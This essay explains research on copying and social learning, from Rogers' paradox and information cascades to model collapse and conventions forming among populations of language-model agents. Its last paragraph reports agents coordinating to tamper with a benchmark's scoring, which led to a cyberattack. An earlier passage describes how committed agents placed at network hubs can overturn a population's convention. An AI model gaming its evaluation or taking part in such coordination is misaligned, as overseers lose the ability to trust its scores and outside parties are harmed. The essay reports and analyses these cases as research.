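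If Anna and Ben share beliefs before their first hires, both end up valuing X at 0.4 and Y at 0.6, so Ben hires Y too and neither discovers that they undervalue X. If they watch each other's results instead, Ben hires X and Anna sees that it is worth 0.9. After two rounds, her estimate of X has risen from 0.2 to 0.725 and her estimate of Y has fallen to 0.55, so she switches to X.

In the simulations, sharing beliefs was not always worse than observing, because it narrows the search and saves time the pair would otherwise spend on poor options. Observing worked better when there were few options, large differences between them and no time pressure. Park and Puranam therefore suggest that explaining an algorithm's reasons to the people who work with it may not always help them learn together. Similarly, Derex and colleagues' wheel builders who inherited an incomplete theory understood less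 about the factor it left out.

The comparison with Anthropic's training is loose. The simulated learners exchange estimates of what works rather than principles about how to behave, and a developer usually has good grounds for thinking blackmail is wrong. The risk is greater for a principle that is only roughly right, such as a rule about when software may act without human approval. If a model follows the rule everywhere, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so the developer may never learn that the rule requires approval too often or too rarely.

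## What happens when many agents copy one another?

Park and Puranam simulated managers in pairs, and each manager also got results of its own. In a larger population, an agent may copy another agent that was itself copying. Whoever started the chain may have had a good reason for the behaviour, but under conditions that have since changed.

### Copiers who gain nothing

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) imagined a species whose members either learn alone or copy a random member of the previous generation. The environment has two possible states, and each calls for a different behaviour. An animal gains a benefit b from the right behaviour and loses b from the wrong one. In each generation, the environment's state is redrawn with probability u, with both states equally likely.

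Suppose b is 10 and u is 0.1. Learning alone always finds the right behaviour but costs 4, so a lone learner ends up with 6. Copying is free but may be out of date. If a share p of the population copies, the chance that someone first learned a copied behaviour τ generations ago is p^(τ−1) × (1 − p), and the chance that the environment has not been redrawn since then is (1 − u)^τ. After a redraw, an old behaviour is as likely to be wrong as right, so it is worth 0 on average. Adding up all the possible ages gives a copier an average of

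b(1 − p)(1 − u) / [1 − p(1 − u)]

| Share of the population that copies | Average for a copier | Average for the population |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| 83% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The first copiers do well because nearly everyone they copy has just checked the environment. Copying spreads as long as copiers earn more than lone learners, who earn 6, and this lasts until copiers make up five-sixths of the population. By then, the average copied behaviour is six generations old and everyone earns 6, the same as if nobody had ever copied. The population would be better off with about half its members copying, but copying spreads past that point because a copier still earns more than a lone learner.

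This result became known as Rogers' paradox because people usually assume that copying spread among humans by benefiting them. Rogers concluded that any benefit from human culture must come from something his model leaves out.

His model doesn't let copiers notice when a behaviour fails. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) proposed a learner that copies first and learns alone only if the result is unsatisfactory. If everyone in our example does this, the whole previous generation ended up with the right behaviour. A copied behaviour is then wrong only if the environment has just switched, which happens 5% of the time. Agents learn alone only in those cases, and doing so subtracts 4, so the average is 10 − 0.05 × 4 = 9.8.

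*Rogers' paradox* simulated this idea with all three kinds of learner in a population of 1,000. The critical learners took over almost completely and did better than a population of lone learners would have. Enquist and colleagues found that critical learning resists invasion by the other two strategies unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very quickly, or copying carries a much larger penalty than learning alone.

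The figure of 9.8 also assumes that copiers find out immediately, and without extra effort, that a behaviour has failed. The sphere agent could have found out this way, since it lost a point at each wrong sphere. A family eating badly prepared manioc can't, so copying first and checking later gives it little protection.

### A tournament for copiers

Rogers compared only two strategies. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, invited anyone to submit one to a computer tournament, with a first prize of €10,000, and received 104 entries. Each strategy controlled simulated agents that could learn up to 100 behaviours. Most behaviours paid little, a few paid a lot, and the payoffs changed from time to time. In each round, an agent made one of three moves:

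- Innovate: learn a random new behaviour and its exact payoff.
- Observe: learn a behaviour that another agent is performing, with possible errors in both the behaviour and its payoff.
- Exploit: perform a known behaviour and collect the payoff.

Agents died at random, and agents with higher average payoffs were more likely to produce the replacements, which usually inherited the parent's strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population in the last quarter of a 10,000-round simulation. The strategies first competed in pairs, and the best ten then competed all together.

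The winning strategy, discountmachine, did at least 95% of its learning by observing, although most theories had predicted that a mixture of copying and innovating would win. When the organisers altered it to learn only by innovating, it came last among the finalists. Copying won even though innovating took no longer and agents learned nothing new from 53% of their observations in the first stage, mostly because they already knew the behaviour.

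Rendell and colleagues attribute the success of copying to what demonstrators choose to display. An agent that exploits usually performs the best behaviour it knows, so it has already filtered out the worse ones. If the average payoff is 10, an innovator picking at random can expect 10. With the tournament's distribution of payoffs, the better of two random behaviours yields 15 on average, and the best of five yields about 23. A copier benefits from this search without knowing why the behaviour works. When the organisers changed the simulation so that copiers couldn't benefit from the filtering, copying did badly.

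The winner also took account of the age of its information. It estimated the current value of a behaviour learned i rounds ago as

w(1 − q)^i + m[1 − (1 − q)^i]

where w is the remembered payoff, m is the average payoff of all behaviours and q is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in any round. If a behaviour paid 30 ten rounds ago, the average is 10 and q is 0.05, the estimate is about 22. This is a crude substitute for knowing the conditions under which the behaviour was right. The agent can't tell whether they still hold, so it gradually stops relying on them.

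The tournament did not resolve Rogers's worry, because strategies scored points for spreading, not for making the population better off. The strategies that ranked highest tended to produce lower average payoffs when every agent in the population used the same strategy. In mixed populations, those that learned only by observing could copy other agents' innovations. On their own, they depended on copying errors to introduce new behaviours, and their payoffs fell when the organisers removed those errors.

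Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, ran a second tournament, with 51 entries, in which agents could also spend a round improving a behaviour they knew. Agents that copied the behaviour got the improvements too. Improving a behaviour rarely benefited the agent that did it. Strategies that improved behaviours selectively did best while the behaviours were still developing, but simple copying did well once the behaviours were highly refined. This fits the view that overimitation is a sensible default for people who inherit elaborate techniques. However, every refinement in the simulation raised the payoff by assumption, so useless or harmful steps could not build up as they can in real traditions.

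### When the first two are wrong

In the tournament, demonstrators filtered behaviours by trying them. If agents choose before they see any results, copying can hide information instead.

*How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) describes a classroom experiment. An urn holds three balls, either two yellow and one blue or two blue and one yellow. Students come up one at a time, draw a ball, look at it without showing anyone else, and put it back. Each then tells the whole class their guess about which colour is in the majority.

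Suppose the urn is mostly yellow, so each draw is yellow two times in three. The first student announces the colour she drew. If the second student draws the other colour, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume that he goes with his own ball. Both of them are therefore wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If both say "blue", the third student says "blue" even if she draws yellow, because two blue draws outweigh her one yellow. Her guess therefore gives the fourth student no information about what she drew. The fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that.

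Economists call this an information cascade, in which each agent's best choice is the same whatever its private information. The first two students are both right with probability 4/9, which starts a correct cascade, and both wrong with probability 1/9, which starts a wrong one. Otherwise they disagree, their evidence cancels out, and the next two students are in the same position as the first two. The class therefore ends up in a wrong cascade with probability (1/9)/(1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5. A student who ignored everyone else would be wrong one time in three, so copying helps. But the hundredth student may hear 99 people say "blue" on the evidence of only two balls. The Noisy Channel's *An Information Cascade* (2010) points out that if the students could see every ball drawn, the chance of error would shrink towards zero as the class grew.

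Every student here reasons correctly, but an action reveals less than the evidence behind it, and sometimes reveals nothing. Small details can make this worse. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) considers students who toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. This makes the second student's guess less informative and raises the chance of a wrong cascade from 1/5 to 2/7. An overconfident student who always trusted his own ball would help the rest of the class, because his guess would reveal which ball he had drawn.

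Cascades are also fragile. If someone shows the class a yellow ball during a blue cascade, the net evidence for blue falls to a single draw, and the next student's own ball matters again. Peres and colleagues showed that a few people who ignore the others can have the same effect. In their model, the student at position t has a probability proportional to 1/t of guessing from her own draw alone. For this urn, the best probability is about 35/t, so nearly everyone early on guesses independently, but only 3.5% of students around position 1,000 do. The chance of error then falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/t. The other students only need to know how likely each person was to guess independently, not who did.

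Agents that copy can also go wrong if they see only some of the choices others made. Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, studied agents who are more likely to see some actions than others. Suppose a shop's website shows 90% of decisions to buy a product and 30% of decisions not to buy it. A visitor who sees 90 purchases and 60 refusals should infer about 100 purchases and 200 refusals, so most people turned the product down. Zhao proved that agents who know the display rates can correct for them and eventually learn the truth, if their private information is sometimes strong enough. But even tiny errors in their beliefs about the rates can make learning fail. An AI system that learns from edited demonstrations or popular web pages rarely has any record of what was left out.

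A population that starts out mostly wrong may learn better if its agents are slower to agree. Liu, Lawry and Crosscombe (2026), in *Imprecise Belief Fusion Improves Multi-agent Social Learning*, simulated agents that each keep a list of possibilities they have not ruled out. When two agents' lists overlap enough, both keep only the possibilities the lists share. Otherwise, both adopt the combined list. Requiring more overlap left the agents less certain but improved learning in populations with a strong initial bias towards wrong beliefs.

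### Copying down the generations

Real robots add copying errors because their sensors and motors are noisy. In *On the Evolution of Behaviors through Embodied Imitation* (2015), Erbas, Bull and Winfield had small wheeled robots watch one another's movement patterns through their own sensors and reproduce them. Each copy differed a little from the original, and other robots then copied the copy. Over many rounds, the patterns changed into ones that the robots could copy more accurately, but such patterns need not be useful.

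Reward can help agents improve on what they copy. Cook and colleagues' reinforcement learners improved over generations because each one also practised the task and earned reward for doing it well, so it could discard what didn't work. The robots received no such reward for their movement patterns.

Training language models repeatedly on the output of earlier models resembles the robots' situation. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained this way lose rare material first and get worse with each generation. Rare facts can disappear by chance. If a fact appears in one text in 1,000 and a model writes 1,000 texts for its successor, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of them mentions it, in which case the successor can't learn it from them. Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when they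 kept a tenth of the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) showed that in a simple statistical model, the error caused by noise after n rounds is n times that of the first round if each round's output replaces the old data. If the output is added to the old data instead, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first round. So most of the loss comes from discarding the original data, although keeping it doesn't correct mistakes it already contains.

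### Conventions among language models

Language models can also influence one another while they run, with no further training. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested this with the naming game. In each round, two agents chosen at random each pick a name from a short list. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Whole populations settled on one name, even though agents remembered only their own recent rounds and weren't rewarded for making the whole group agree.

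Agents can reach agreement quickly. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared several language models with a standard mathematical version of the game, which takes a median of 2,076 interactions to reach consensus. The language models that converged did so 2 to 28 times faster.

Ashery and colleagues also found that a population could favour a name that its members did not favour when tested individually, which they call collective bias. This could happen if, for example, agents chose A and B equally often when they had no memories, but chose A 60% of the time after a mismatch. Developers who tested only individual agents without memories would find no preference, but the population would drift towards A.

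Critics objected that the models may simply be reproducing accounts of such games from their training text. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points to the collective bias, which appeared even when individual agents were initially unbiased. This answer is reasonable because the knowledge that groups tend to agree wouldn't indicate which name should win. But the bias doesn't show that the models would form conventions as readily in less familiar situations.

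The size of a group can also affect which behaviour it settles on. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) studied large populations using simulated agents, which chose between two words with probabilities taken from real models. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), small populations could settle on either word, but above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same one. That threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A trial with 20 agents may therefore be a poor guide to what thousands would do.

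Who meets whom can also affect the outcome. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of simulated agents, based on four models from 2024 and 2025, in populations of 1,000 to 100,000. In one test, 100,000 agents based on GPT-4o chose between "she" and "he". When any agent could meet any other, they settled on "she" in every run. When each agent could meet only four others, they settled on "he" in every run. Such reversals occurred in only 2 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement.

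### Overturning a convention

A minority of agents that never change their choice can sometimes convert everyone else. In experiments with people, this takes about 25% of the group. Passaro and colleagues cite figures from 2% to 67% for language models, depending on the model. In one run described in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, six committed agents, a quarter of the population, overturned an established convention in 162 interactions. That run was chosen as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

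The committed agents' positions in the network can matter more than their number. Passaro and colleagues built networks of 10,000 agents in which most had few contacts and some, called hubs, had many. They measured how many committed agents it took to overturn a convention in at least half the runs.

| Position of the committed agents | Median share needed | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | 300 |
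| Random | 16% | 1,600 |
| Agents with the fewest contacts | 35% | 3,500 |

In these networks, a typical hub took part in about 13 interactions per round, while an agent with few contacts took part in about one. An attacker who controlled the hubs would therefore reach many more agents. The simulated agents chose between only two words and had no reason to prefer either, so agents with evidence for their choices may be harder to convert.

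In mixed groups, influence also depends on the model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) ran naming games with models from seven families and found that groups adopted the stronger model's convention. Language models tend to repeat whatever most of their remembered interactions favoured, and larger models do this more consistently. A model that sticks to one word gives its partners more examples of it, and they begin to repeat it too. The game had no correct answer, so the stronger model did not win by being right. If the same thing happens when there is a correct answer, a capable model's mistake could spread further than a weaker model's.

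Agents working on real tasks can also coordinate on harmful behaviour. Passaro and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents organised projects to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark they were working on, which led to a successful cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Their short account doesn't show how much of this came from copying and how much from agents having the same idea independently. Agents running on the same model are likely to share ideas and mistakes. Their private judgements are then not independent, unlike the students' draws from the urn, so even agents that could see all the evidence behind one another's choices might agree on the wrong answer.
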